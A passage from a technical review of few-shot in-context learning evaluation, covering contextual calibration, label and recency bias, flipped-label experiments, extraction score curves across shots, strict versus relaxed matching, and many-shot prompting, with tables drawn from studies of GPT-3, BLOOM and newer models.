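| | 175B | 30.4 → 48.2 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 45.2 → 60.7 | 59.6 → 65.0 |
| RTE | 2.7B | 44.8 → 49.5 | 49.6 → 50.4 | 44.0 → 54.5 | 49.2 → 54.8 |
| | 175B | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 57.2 → 71.4 | 67.3 → 79.1 | 59.1 → 79.9 | 54.0 → 82.0 |
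| | 175B | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| DBPedia | 2.7B | 36.0 → 38.7 | 25.9 → 61.6 | 61.0 → 66.0 | 72.6 → 74.8 |
| | 175B | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |

Calibration can reverse the apparent effect of adding demonstrations. On SST-2, the smaller model's raw score falls from 67.3% at one shot to 54.0% at eight, while its calibrated score rises at every step, from 71.4% to 82.0%. Calibration can also matter more than model size. On zero-shot AGNews, the calibrated small model beats the uncalibrated large one, which has about 65 times as many parameters, by 19.3 points.

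Calibration doesn't prevent every drop in score as shots are added. Without it, the smaller model scores lower with one demonstration than with none on four of the six datasets. In Zhao and colleagues' table, calibration removes only the drop on DBPedia, although they write that it removes three of the four. The drops on AGNews and TREC shrink to between 2 and 4 points, while the one on CB grows from 11 points to 17. The large model's calibrated score on TREC still falls from 75.7% at one shot to 66.9% at eight.

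### What calibration did to BLOOM

The BLOOM scores in the first table above are the calibrated ones, but Dakle and colleagues also report the raw scores. This is how much calibration changed each model's score, averaged over the four numbers of shots:

| Dataset | bloom-560m | bloom-1b7 |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | +14.7 | +26.6 |
| TREC | +12.2 | +12.9 |
| SST-2 | +2.2 | −1.4 |
| RTE | −0.2 | +0.1 |
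| CB | −8.7 | −13.5 |

The largest gain at a single setting is on one-shot AGNews, where calibration raises bloom-1b7 by 33.5 points, from 36.6% to 70.2%. The best and worst of the five models at this setting are 17.7 points apart. On AGNews, TREC and CB, calibration changed each BLOOM model's average score by more than the gap between the two calibrated models, one of which has three times as many parameters as the other. On SST-2, however, the larger model's advantage of about 10 points is much greater than the effect of calibration. Comparing published few-shot classification scores therefore requires knowing whether each one is calibrated.

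As with GPT-3, calibration changes how the score varies with the number of shots. The raw score of bloom-560m on SST-2 falls with each increase in shots tested, from 73.3% at zero shots to 57.2% at eight. The calibrated score is 67.1% at zero shots and 69.5% at eight.

The large losses on CB are weak evidence of a serious failure of calibration, because the raw scores didn't measure much either. Both BLOOM models have exactly the same raw one-shot result, an average of 28.21% with a standard deviation of 15.75. A model would get this result if it gave all 56 passages the same label within each draw, and that label was right for 5 passages in two draws and for 23 in the other three. The draws differed only in their demonstration, so the demonstration rather than the passage almost certainly decided every answer. Even at eight shots, the raw result of bloom-1b7 (42.14%, with a standard deviation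 of 2.14) fits four draws with exactly 23 correct answers and one with 26.

It could do so because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in that number. Suppose that the empty input gives three labels probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. After calibration, the first label cannot score more than 1/0.9 = 1.11, and the third label beats that whenever its probability for a passage exceeds 2.2%. A small error in estimating the 2% can then change a large share of the predictions.

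On most other tasks, including the extraction slots, calibration changed BLOOM's scores little. Dakle and colleagues took this as a sign that BLOOM is less sensitive than GPT models to the demonstrations and their order. But a model that gives every input the same label also looks insensitive. In *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how often rewording the instruction or reordering the demonstrations changed the labels predicted by GPT-J and GPT-Neo, two open models from EleutherAI, on ten classification datasets. After they corrected for label bias, the predictions changed about twice as often on average, and up to 2.8 times as often.

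Zhao and colleagues also tested gpt2-xl, using the code that Dakle and colleagues later used. In the earlier study, calibration lowered the model's zero-shot CB score from 44.6% to 17.9%. The later study reports a similarly low 8.9%, which supports the assumption that its GPT scores are calibrated too. The two studies' scores also differ on other datasets. On SST-2, for example, the calibrated zero-shot score is 82.0% in the earlier study and 69.2% in the later one, although the printed templates match and zero-shot prompts contain no examples that could differ. The cause is probably an unreported detail, such as the selection of test items. This 13-point gap for a single model is larger than many of the gaps between models in the first table.

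### Whether the labels in the demonstrations matter

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that demonstrations need not be correctly labelled to improve scores, even though models can rely heavily on the labels in a prompt. They tested six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. When they replaced each demonstration's label with a random one from the same set, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, on average 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and remained well above zero-shot scores.

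The researchers then changed other parts of the prompt to find out what the demonstrations contributed. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model scored labels in the usual way. The researchers concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format, and that the model can already match inputs to labels. This would also explain why scores improved little beyond eight demonstrations, since a few examples are enough to convey a format.

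The result is compatible with majority-label bias. Labels drawn uniformly at random disrupt the link between inputs and labels, but they don't favour any class on average.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) challenged the finding on the grounds that averages hid large differences between datasets. It fitted a straight line to accuracy as the share of correctly labelled demonstrations varied:

accuracy = a + s × (share of correct labels)

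The slope s measures how sensitive the score is to correct labels. It averaged 0.309 across 17 datasets, so going from all-correct to all-wrong labels would lower the score by about 31 points. It was 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset and slightly negative on a few others. The original experiments partly used the "channel" method, which scores how probable the input is given each label, rather than how probable each label is given the input. This method is less sensitive to wrong labels. Calibration also reduces this sensitivity.

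Sensitivity was lowest, below 0.1, on tasks that the models could barely do. This is a serious problem for the original averages, because a model that is already guessing does no worse when the labels become random. In the running example, RTE would make labels look irrelevant for this reason.

The effect of demonstrations also depends on model size. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations, so that favourable reviews were labelled Negative and unfavourable ones Positive, but scored the answers against the true labels. In this test, a model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its normal accuracy, while the accuracy of one that follows them perfectly falls towards zero. With 16 demonstrations per class, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models changed little. The original GPT-3 models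 fell no further than chance, so the flipped labels could disrupt their predictions but not reverse them.

Instruction tuning made models less able to override the usual meanings of labels. Google's PaLM base models scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, but the instruction-tuned versions didn't fall below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored some of this ability by fine-tuning models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols, so the models had to learn what each symbol meant from the demonstrations.

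The disagreement thus comes mostly from averaging over different datasets, scoring methods and models. Evaluators can't assume wrong labels are harmless, so they have good reason to read a handful of demonstrations before using them in thousands of prompts.

### Later calibration methods

Several methods still divide out a bias but estimate it differently. Prototypical calibration, which Chen and colleagues used to correct for label bias, sorts the model's probability outputs into clusters and matches each cluster to a label, so it can place the cut-off wherever the outputs separate. Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts, because a model may favour one label for any text that resembles, say, a social media post.

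Batch calibration, as *TriCalRAG* (2026) describes it, needs no empty input because it estimates the bias from the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled items. If a model gives Positive an average probability of 68% over a batch of reviews, the correction divides each review's Positive probability by 0.68 and its Negative probability by 0.32. This assumes that the labels are about equally common in the batch. On CB, where half the items have one label and about a tenth have another, part of the measured bias would be the true frequency of the labels. The method also raises a question of fairness, because the prediction for one test item depends on the other items. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) treats batch calibration as a way to find where a bias arises rather than as a fix to deploy.

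Labels with several tokens pose a further problem. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that contextual calibration looks only at the first token, which for the TREC label "Abbreviation" is "Ab". Its own method, NCC, calibrates the probability of the whole label. Calibration is also harder when a system selects new demonstrations for every test item, because each prompt then has its own bias and estimating it needs extra model runs. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses this case, which matters more for deployed systems than for tests with a fixed prompt.

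### Retests on newer models

Majority-label and recency bias also occur in models other than GPT-3. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. One task was to label descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", every model's accuracy on the dog descriptions was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced demonstrations. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were.

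Recency bias was just as strong. A single demonstration with the other label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. In a version with four animals, leaving one label out of the demonstrations reduced its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4. This matters for a task with six labels, where four random demonstrations always leave out at least two. Liu's test sets are small, but the differences are far too large to be sampling error. The accuracies cover only the items whose label the prompt disfavours, so overall accuracy would fall less.

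Contextual calibration removed the effect on an arithmetic task but left a gap of 40 points on the dog and cat task. The correction assumes that the bias is the same for every item, so it can't recover the right answer if the demonstrations also change how the model responds to each item's content.

Random labels reduced performance more here than in the experiments of Min and colleagues. On the task with four animals, accuracy was between 45% and 73% with random labels and between 78% and 92% with correct, balanced labels.

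Label imbalance can also distort an evaluation when a language model grades the answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) showed Llama 3.1 8B four graded examples and had it decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. With three acceptances and one rejection among the examples, the model accepted 86.0% of the answers in one dataset, whereas human annotators accepted 56.5%. With one acceptance and three rejections, it accepted 58.0%, close to the human rate, so only the acceptance-heavy examples biased it noticeably. The evidence for this asymmetry is limited because the study tested only one set of examples for each kind of imbalance, and the acceptance-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. With a single example, though, prompts containing an acceptance also gave higher scores than prompts containing a rejection, by 5.1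 and 7.4 points on the two datasets.

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, found a similar one-shot effect in instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For most of them, the label of the single demonstration significantly affected accuracy, and a demonstration in which the second sentence followed from the first worked best. A few examples that covered every label did at least as well as larger sets.

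Results for flipped labels are less settled. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correctly labelled demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 and 85.6% on AGNews. With flipped labels, it scored 47.4% and 43.9%. The labels clearly mattered, but the model followed the flipped labels on only about half of the SST-2 reviews. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the usual meaning of a label, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate doesn't support the conclusion, because it counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

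*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also found that prompting alone struggled with reversed yes-or-no answers, while fine-tuning did much better. In contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models learned flipped labels from demonstrations, including some with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters. The disagreement probably comes in part from different standards of success, since the second study looked for gains as demonstrations were added, which are much easier to achieve than a complete reversal.

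None of these studies repeated the comparison of label names with their frequency on the web, so the evidence for common-token bias still comes mainly from GPT-3. It is also unclear how much the chat format changes the other biases. In Liu's tests with plain-text prompts, demonstrations that all had the same label lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models by 52 to 87 points. With its chat template, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct lost only 18 points, and the effect reversed for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

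## How scores change with the number of shots in extraction

In extraction, scores usually start very low, jump with the first demonstration and then rise slowly. The table shows the average scores in percent for a few of the 13 slots that Dakle and colleagues tested, with the standard deviation across draws in parentheses.

| Slot | Model | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
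| ATIS departure day | gpt2-medium | 5.4 | 81.5 (8.8) | 77.2 (9.9) | 79.2 (9.6) |
| ATIS airline | gpt2-medium | 11.8 | 41.5 (19.5) | 46.2 (18.2) | 61.1 (11.9) |
| MIT Director | bloom-1b7 | 27.5 | 77.9 (4.5) | 84.4 (2.2) | 83.8 (2.2) |
| MIT Year | gpt2-medium | 92.4 | 87.8 (6.2) | 93.1 (1.4) | 93.2 (2.2) |
| MIT Opinion | gpt2-medium | 0.0 | 7.5 (6.7) | 37.8 (7.5) | 47.5 (3.7) |
| MIT Plot | gpt2-medium | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.1) | 1.0 (0.5) | 1.4 (0.7) |

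All 65 combinations of model and slot score higher with eight shots than with zero. Averaged over the slots, the first demonstration accounts for between 52% and 74% of each model's gain from zero shots to eight. On the departure day slot, for example, one demonstration raises gpt2-medium's score from 5.4% to 81.5%, and seven more add nothing. The first demonstration lowers the score in only four of the 65 combinations, compared with 13 of 25 in classification (nine of 20 without RTE).

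### What the first demonstration conveys

One departure-day item is the sentence "monday morning i would like to fly from columbus to indianapolis", followed by "Depart date - Day name:". The reference answer is "monday". Without a demonstration, a base model might write "monday morning", "monday" and a date, or the right word followed by more text on the same line. Exact match gives no credit for any of these. A demonstration shows only a weekday followed by a line break, and a model that copies this pattern gets most items right.

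A model can't learn what a weekday is from one example, so nearly all of the 76-point gain must come from the example showing what kind of answer is expected. Zhao and colleagues found an even larger gain on the same slot, where the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without calibration went from 4.0% to 97.9% with one demonstration.

If this explanation is right, the first demonstration should matter little when the form of the answer is obvious, as in MIT Year, where the answer is usually just a number. Two of the GPT-type models, gpt2-medium and gpt-neo, score 92.4% with no demonstrations, and one demonstration lowers the scores of all three GPT-type models by 1 to 5 points. But one demonstration raises bloom-560m from 49.0% to 85.0%, so not every model gets even this format right without one.

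Scores on MIT Plot stay low as shots are added, because one demonstration can't establish where long phrases should begin and end. In the query about a Soviet science-fiction classic "about a mysterious planet", the plot could begin at "about", "a" or "mysterious". A demonstration shows where the annotator cut one phrase, which is little help with the next. Longer answers are also harder to match exactly. If a model gets each word right with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it gets a one-word answer right 90% of the time and a ten-word answer only 35% of the time. The slot has roughly 1,450 test items, so the low scores aren't due to a small sample. Exact match is probably the wrong metric here, although the scores don't show how often the models found roughly the right passage.

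On MIT Opinion, the average score over the five models rises gradually, from 0% at zero shots to 16% at one, 36% at four and 49% at eight. The word "Opinion:" doesn't specify which words to copy, and it presumably takes several examples to make that clear.

The format explanation may also account for where some curves stop rising. On MIT Genre, all five models score between 54% and 57% at eight shots, and both GPT-3 models that Zhao and colleagues tested on it score 59.0%. The larger one has about 37 times as many parameters as gpt2-medium but scores only 3 points higher. Many of the remaining errors are probably disagreements with the annotators about how much of a phrase such as "soviet science fiction" belongs to the genre, since a model of that size seems unlikely to fail to recognise a film genre in four queries out of ten.

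### The trap in comparing gains

Dakle and colleagues conclude that a single demonstration helps BLOOM more than it helps GPT-type models in extraction. They report an average gain of 22.67 points for bloom-560m and 12.78 for the best GPT-type model. Their own tables give larger gains:

| Model | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots | Gain from first demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-neo-1.3B | 23.1 | 39.8 | 45.1 | 48.5 | 16.7 |
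| gpt2-xl | 19.2 | 34.0 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 14.8 |
| gpt2-medium | 14.7 | 32.3 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 17.6 |
| bloom-1b7 | 14.5 | 40.3 | 46.8 | 49.5 | 25.8 |
| bloom-560m | 9.0 | 34.7 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 25.6 |

The averages in the paper probably cover only 12 slots, because leaving out ATIS departure day reproduces both printed figures to within 0.01 points. Departure day has the largest jump for every model, and including it narrows the gap between the best BLOOM gain and the best GPT-type gain from 9.9 points to 8.2.

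BLOOM still gains more, but largely because it starts lower. After one demonstration, bloom-1b7 is within half a point of gpt-neo, having started 9 points behind. Similarly, bloom-560m catches up with gpt2-xl, and they end up at 34.7% and 34.0%. The low start doesn't fully explain the larger gains, since gpt2-medium starts level with bloom-1b7 and finishes 8 points below it.

A large gain can therefore mean either that a model learns well from examples or that it handled the zero-shot prompt badly. Someone choosing a model should compare scores at the number of shots they intend to use.

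### Spread across draws

Some demonstrations convey the format much better than others. On ATIS airline, the standard deviation across draws exceeds 10 points in 11 of the 15 averages with at least one demonstration. The largest is 19.5 points, for gpt2-medium at one shot, which gives a standard error of about 8.7 points with five draws. The model's rise from 41.5% at one shot to 46.2% at four could easily be due to chance, but the jump from 11.8% to 41.5% is too large to explain that way.

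The spread was even wider in one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, which involved extracting the departure day. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 42.3% at one shot, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points. The standard deviation was only 0.6 points for the 13-billion-parameter model, which evidently could do the task with any demonstration.

One likely cause is that models repeat answers from the demonstrations. On LAMA, the test of factual recall, the smaller model did this in 50.2% of its four-shot answers, though a repeated answer was correct for only 24.7% of the items. In extraction, a repeated answer is wrong unless the new sentence has the same answer.

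Contextual calibration can reduce this. For generated answers, Zhao and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the first token over the whole vocabulary, because the first token largely determines the rest of the answer. Calibration raised the smaller model's one-shot score on departure day from 42.3% to 65.6%. On MIT Director, the first demonstration lowered the same model's uncalibrated score from 46.3% to 42.0%, and calibration raised the one-shot score to 53.5%. By eight shots, calibration made almost no difference there.

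### The same curve in newer models

Newer models start much higher, but the first demonstration still often gives the largest gain. Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli (2026), in *IntLawNER*, tested nine models on finding references to treaties, resolutions, court cases and other authorities in international legal texts. The test set has 605 sentences with 1,660 references. An answer counts only if its boundaries and its type are both exactly right. The score is F1, computed from the precision and recall of the predicted spans. (F1 scores in this section are out of 100.)

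On a separate development set, four of the models averaged 76.3 with no demonstrations, 83.6 with one, and 84.6 with either three or five. The first demonstration raised the average by about 7 points even though the zero-shot prompt already contained detailed definitions of every type.

Five demonstrations raised every model's score on the test set, from a gain of 0.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 14.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from eighth place to second, while GPT-5.5 fell from first to third. The 95% intervals for most scores are plus or minus 2 to 3 points, so the smallest gains and the order of the top three are uncertain.

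Much of the improvement came from rare types. On soft law, meaning non-binding instruments such as declarations and action plans, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 17.5 to 70.8. The test set has only 37 such references, but the intervals for the two scores don't overlap. Skura and colleagues relate these gains to Min and colleagues' finding that demonstrations mainly convey format. That explanation seems too narrow here, because several of the demonstrations contrast a binding convention with a non-binding programme, which is a difference in substance. The study has no random-label condition that could separate the two explanations. Skura and colleagues also chose the demonstrations by hand to illustrate difficult cases, so their results don't measure how scores vary between random selections, which might help less.

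Vasile, Apostol and colleagues (2026) used random demonstrations in *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 4 31B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, 2,717 English sentences and asked it to identify two entities in each and the relation between them, such as cause and effect. In a second version of the task, the prompt marked the entities and the model only had to classify the relation.

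| Task and metric | 0 shots | 1 shot | 3 shots | 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: both entities and the relation right | 32.4 | 37.1 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Extraction: relation right, entities ignored | 56.3 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.5 |
| Classification: F1 averaged over relations | 65.5 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |

Classification scores stay flat, while exact extraction scores rise 4.7 points with the first example and then lose part of that gain as more are added. Vasile and colleagues conclude that the examples act mostly as "output format anchors". They don't report how much scores vary across draws, so the small decline after one shot may be noise.

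*From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) reports how much scores vary between sets of demonstrations in another task, extracting field names and values from the text of scanned forms. It tested two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA 3-8B. The researchers fixed 20 sets of three demonstrations before running the models and used no document twice. Across the five sets with documents of medium complexity, Qwen's score for extracting values ranged from 53.7 to 61.8, and LLaMA's from 55.3 to 63.2.

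LLaMA scored 35.9 with no demonstrations, so whether demonstrations help it hardly depends on the choice of set. Qwen's zero-shot score of 55.2 falls within the range of its three-shot scores, so three demonstrations can help or hurt it depending on which three are used. A study that tried only one set could have reported either result. The test set has just 47 documents, but every set was tested on the same ones. One set of complex documents was so long that it cut off part of the test document in all 47 of Qwen's prompts, which an evaluator would miss without checking prompt lengths.

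Demonstrations don't always help. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025), the F1 for symptoms was 23.0 with no demonstrations and lower with every number tested, however the researchers selected them. But for disease names, two well-chosen demonstrations were enough to raise F1 substantially.

### Strict and relaxed matching

A second, more forgiving metric can show how much of a low score comes from span boundaries. The usual choice is token-level F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

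precision = shared tokens / tokens in the answer

recall = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

Suppose the reference is "soviet science fiction", the model answers "science fiction", and each word counts as a token. Precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.8, while exact match is 0. A model can't inflate F1 by copying the whole sentence, because the extra words reduce precision.

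The gap between strict and relaxed scores varies and can be large. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports an average F1 on open-ended tasks of 20.7 under strict matching, 42.7 under medium matching and 71.3 under lenient matching. Many of the answers contained the right information in different words or with extra detail, so the strict score alone understates how much the models extracted correctly.

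Relaxed matching helps much less in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026). The best zero-shot model, MedGemma-27B, scored 21.8 on exact matching and 33.7 on relaxed matching, while fine-tuned models scored 84.0 to 88.0 and 88.2 to 91.4. Boundary errors lowered the zero-shot model's exact score by about 12 points, but it was still more than 50 points behind the fine-tuned models on relaxed matching, so most of its errors were missed or incorrect entities.

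*Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction* reports that Qwen2.5's best F1 for extracting temporal relations from clinical notes was 40 both with and without demonstrations. Scoring the answers with another language model instead of exact match also gave 40. With only the text of the note in the prompt, demonstrations raised recall from 39% to 53% but lowered precision from 25% to 23%, because the model proposed more relations and most of them were wrong.

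If the jump at one shot comes mainly from better formatting, it should shrink under a metric that ignores format. *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), a study of extracting names from historical texts, is consistent with this. Under its most lenient matching, prompts without examples did better overall than prompts with them, and small improvements appeared only from 16 examples upwards. However, the prompt already included detailed context and instructions, which may have made the examples less useful.

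The scores of Vasile and colleagues give a more direct measure of how often the model gets both entities right when it identifies the right relation. Every exact match also has the right relation, so this share is the first row of their table divided by the second. It is 58% at zero shots, 64% at one, and 60% at three and five. After fine-tuning on nearly 16,000 sentences, it is 88%.

Fine-tuning raised exact match from 32.4% to 71.9%, which Vasile and colleagues attribute to the model learning the output format and the conventions for marking entities. But it also raised the score that ignores entities from 56.3% to 81.6%. If only the marking of entities had improved, exact match would have reached about 50% (56.3% × 71.9/81.6). By this rough estimate, fewer than half of the 39.5 points came from marking entities better, and the rest came from identifying relations as the dataset does.

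Sorting errors by hand is slower but more informative than adding a second score. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* divides predictions into correct entities, wrong entities, missing entities and boundary errors. A better prompt format might fix the boundary errors, but it is unlikely to supply medical knowledge.

### Structured output

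Another way to reduce format errors is to require a structure that a program can read. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, had models rewrite each sentence with tags around the entities and leave the rest unchanged. The closing tag marks where an answer ends, so any text after it can be ignored. The tags also show which occurrence of a word the model labeled. But they don't resolve whether "soviet" belongs inside the tag, so strict and relaxed scores remain useful.

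The evaluator should also count outputs that break the rules. *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification* did so with Qwen3 14B, using up to 60 demonstrations. From zero to five demonstrations, F1 rose from 10.5 to 60.7 and the number of labels outside the permitted list fell from 39 to 9, so part of the gain came from better compliance. From five to 25 demonstrations, F1 rose to 87.7 but invalid labels fell only from 9 to 1, so compliance can't explain much of the second rise. The demonstrations were solved cases chosen for their similarity to each test item, so they probably supplied evidence about the answer.

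### From a few examples to hundreds

In 2023, Ma and colleagues argued in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* that small fine-tuned models were generally better at extraction than large ones. They proposed using a large model only to reconsider the cases that were hard for a small one. Prompts at the time held few examples, and it was unclear how much of the gap more examples would close.

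Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 500 demonstrations in the prompt. One of their four datasets was MIT Movies, but their models had to find all 12 types of entity at once instead of one slot at a time. These are the exact-span F1 scores with randomly chosen demonstrations:

| Model | 0 shots | 5 shots | 100 shots | 500 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 72.1 |
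| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.6 | 58.4 | 66.4 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.8 | 64.7 |

BERT, a much smaller model, scored 61.2 after fine-tuning on the full training set of 7,816 sentences. All four models in the table overtook it by 500 shots, and GPT-4o did so with five. GPT-4o gained 4.5 points from the first five demonstrations and then, more slowly, another 8.3 from the next 495. A curve that looks flat between four and eight shots may therefore still rise considerably with more. *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition* (2025) also found slow growth with GPT-4, whose average F1 rose by 2.5% from five to ten shots and by 1.6% from ten to 20.

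Fine-tuning remains hard to beat on many extraction tasks. On the international legal texts, all nine models scored below a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large when given no demonstrations. With five demonstrations, three scored above it and six below. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 87.3 against the fine-tuned model's 84.9, but their intervals overlapped.

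## Setting the number of shots for instruction-tuned and reasoning models

An instruction-tuned model can get the task and answer format from a sentence of instructions, so demonstrations help it less than they help a base model. They also lengthen every prompt and can lower the score. The right number of shots therefore depends mainly on whether the demonstrations add information missing from the instruction.

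### Classification and generation

Guo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on written reasoning without demonstrations, but they also compared zero and four shots for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Each model answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. Two of the five datasets test whether a model recognises irony or sarcasm in tweets. Each cell shows macro-F1 at zero and four shots.

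| Dataset | Test items | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 500 | 87.9 → 88.5 | 86.7 → 88.1 | 78.3 → 86.0 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| TREC | 500 | 92.6 → 93.4 | 92.3 → 93.4 | 81.8 → 78.3 | 76.0 → 85.9 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 95.3 → 96.0 | 95.3 → 96.2 | 92.9 → 93.8 | 90.6 → 92.8 |
| SemEval-2018 (irony) | 784 | 85.9 → 86.7 | 86.0 → 89.2 | 44.0 → 60.7 | 66.1 → 78.2 |
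| iSarcasmEval | 1,400 | 75.0 → 76.0 | 75.3 → 78.2 | 32.0 → 42.3 | 53.0 → 63.1 |

The AGNews test set seems to have had 500 items. Guo and colleagues list 7,600 items but call the test set a subset, and the four-shot accuracies are all multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 items.

When GPT-5.2 answers directly, four demonstrations add about a point or less on every dataset. It gains about 3 points on irony and sarcasm only when it reasons first. On TREC, its direct accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.6%, which is three more correct answers, while the zero-shot accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.57 points between runs. All 20 four-shot accuracies correspond to a whole number of correct items, so each probably comes from a single run. These results are weak evidence that demonstrations help GPT-5.2 at all on the easier datasets.

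Qwen3-8B gains much more, but a large gain can be misleading. On iSarcasmEval, its direct accuracy rises from 32.1% to 43.9%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model evidently gives one label far too often, and part of the gain probably comes from the demonstrations changing how often it uses each label.

On TREC, four demonstrations lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 3.5 points when it answered directly and raised it by 10 points when it reasoned first. (Guo and colleagues report the loss as a relative change, 4.27%.) The demonstrations did not cover every label, which may have biased the direct answers. The right number of shots for a model may depend on whether it reasons before answering.

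Asking for reasoning can also affect accuracy more than adding demonstrations. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on yes-or-no questions about rules with exceptions, such as whether Tweety flies if birds fly and Tweety is a bird. Demonstrations modestly helped some models. Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by 11 points on average among those that scored above 75% without demonstrations.

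Demonstrations help more consistently when the model has to write text. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) tested 55 open models with up to 15 billion parameters on 11 tasks in Maltese. Without demonstrations, the instruction-tuned models did better on average than the base models on every task. One demonstration raised the average on the generation tasks, which include translation and headline writing, although summaries of EU legal texts hardly improved. Classification results were mixed, with slight losses on three topic datasets.

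The scoring method may explain part of this difference. Micallef and Borg used label scoring for classification, so a model always gave a valid label and did not need to learn a format. In generation, a demonstration shows both the format and the language of the answer. Translating the instruction into Maltese was a poor substitute for demonstrations because it usually lowered the scores.

These averages exclude the nine mT0 and BLOOMZ models, which were tuned on instructions without demonstrations and scored lower when Micallef and Borg added one. The exclusion matters because the largest mT0 model had the second-best overall score without demonstrations. The drop in the nine models' scores also shows that a demonstration can help or hurt an instruction-tuned model, depending on the prompts in its training data.

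### Curves that measure the answer extractor

When a model writes out a solution, a program has to extract the final answer from the text. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* that this program can strongly affect the score. They tested Mathstral-7B (which Mistral trained for mathematics), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K.

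Some demonstrations were human-written solutions from the GSM8K training set, which end with four hash signs and the answer. Others were the model's own solutions to training problems, kept only if the final answer was right. In a variant, the model wrote these solutions after the phrase "Let's think step by step".

The researchers also used two methods to extract the answer: a rule that matched the hash signs followed by a number, and a follow-up prompt telling the model to return only its final answer. They used the follow-up prompt for all the model's own solutions. They averaged the scores over ten runs with different random seeds. The zero-shot column in the table gives the score for the bare problem, except in the last row for each model, where it gives the score for the problem plus the phrase.

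| Model | Demonstrations and extraction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | dataset, rule | – | 60.8 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 72.2 |
| | dataset, follow-up prompt | – | 72.2 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| | dataset and format instruction, follow-up prompt | – | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| | own solutions | 83.8 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| | own solutions, step by step | 86.1 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
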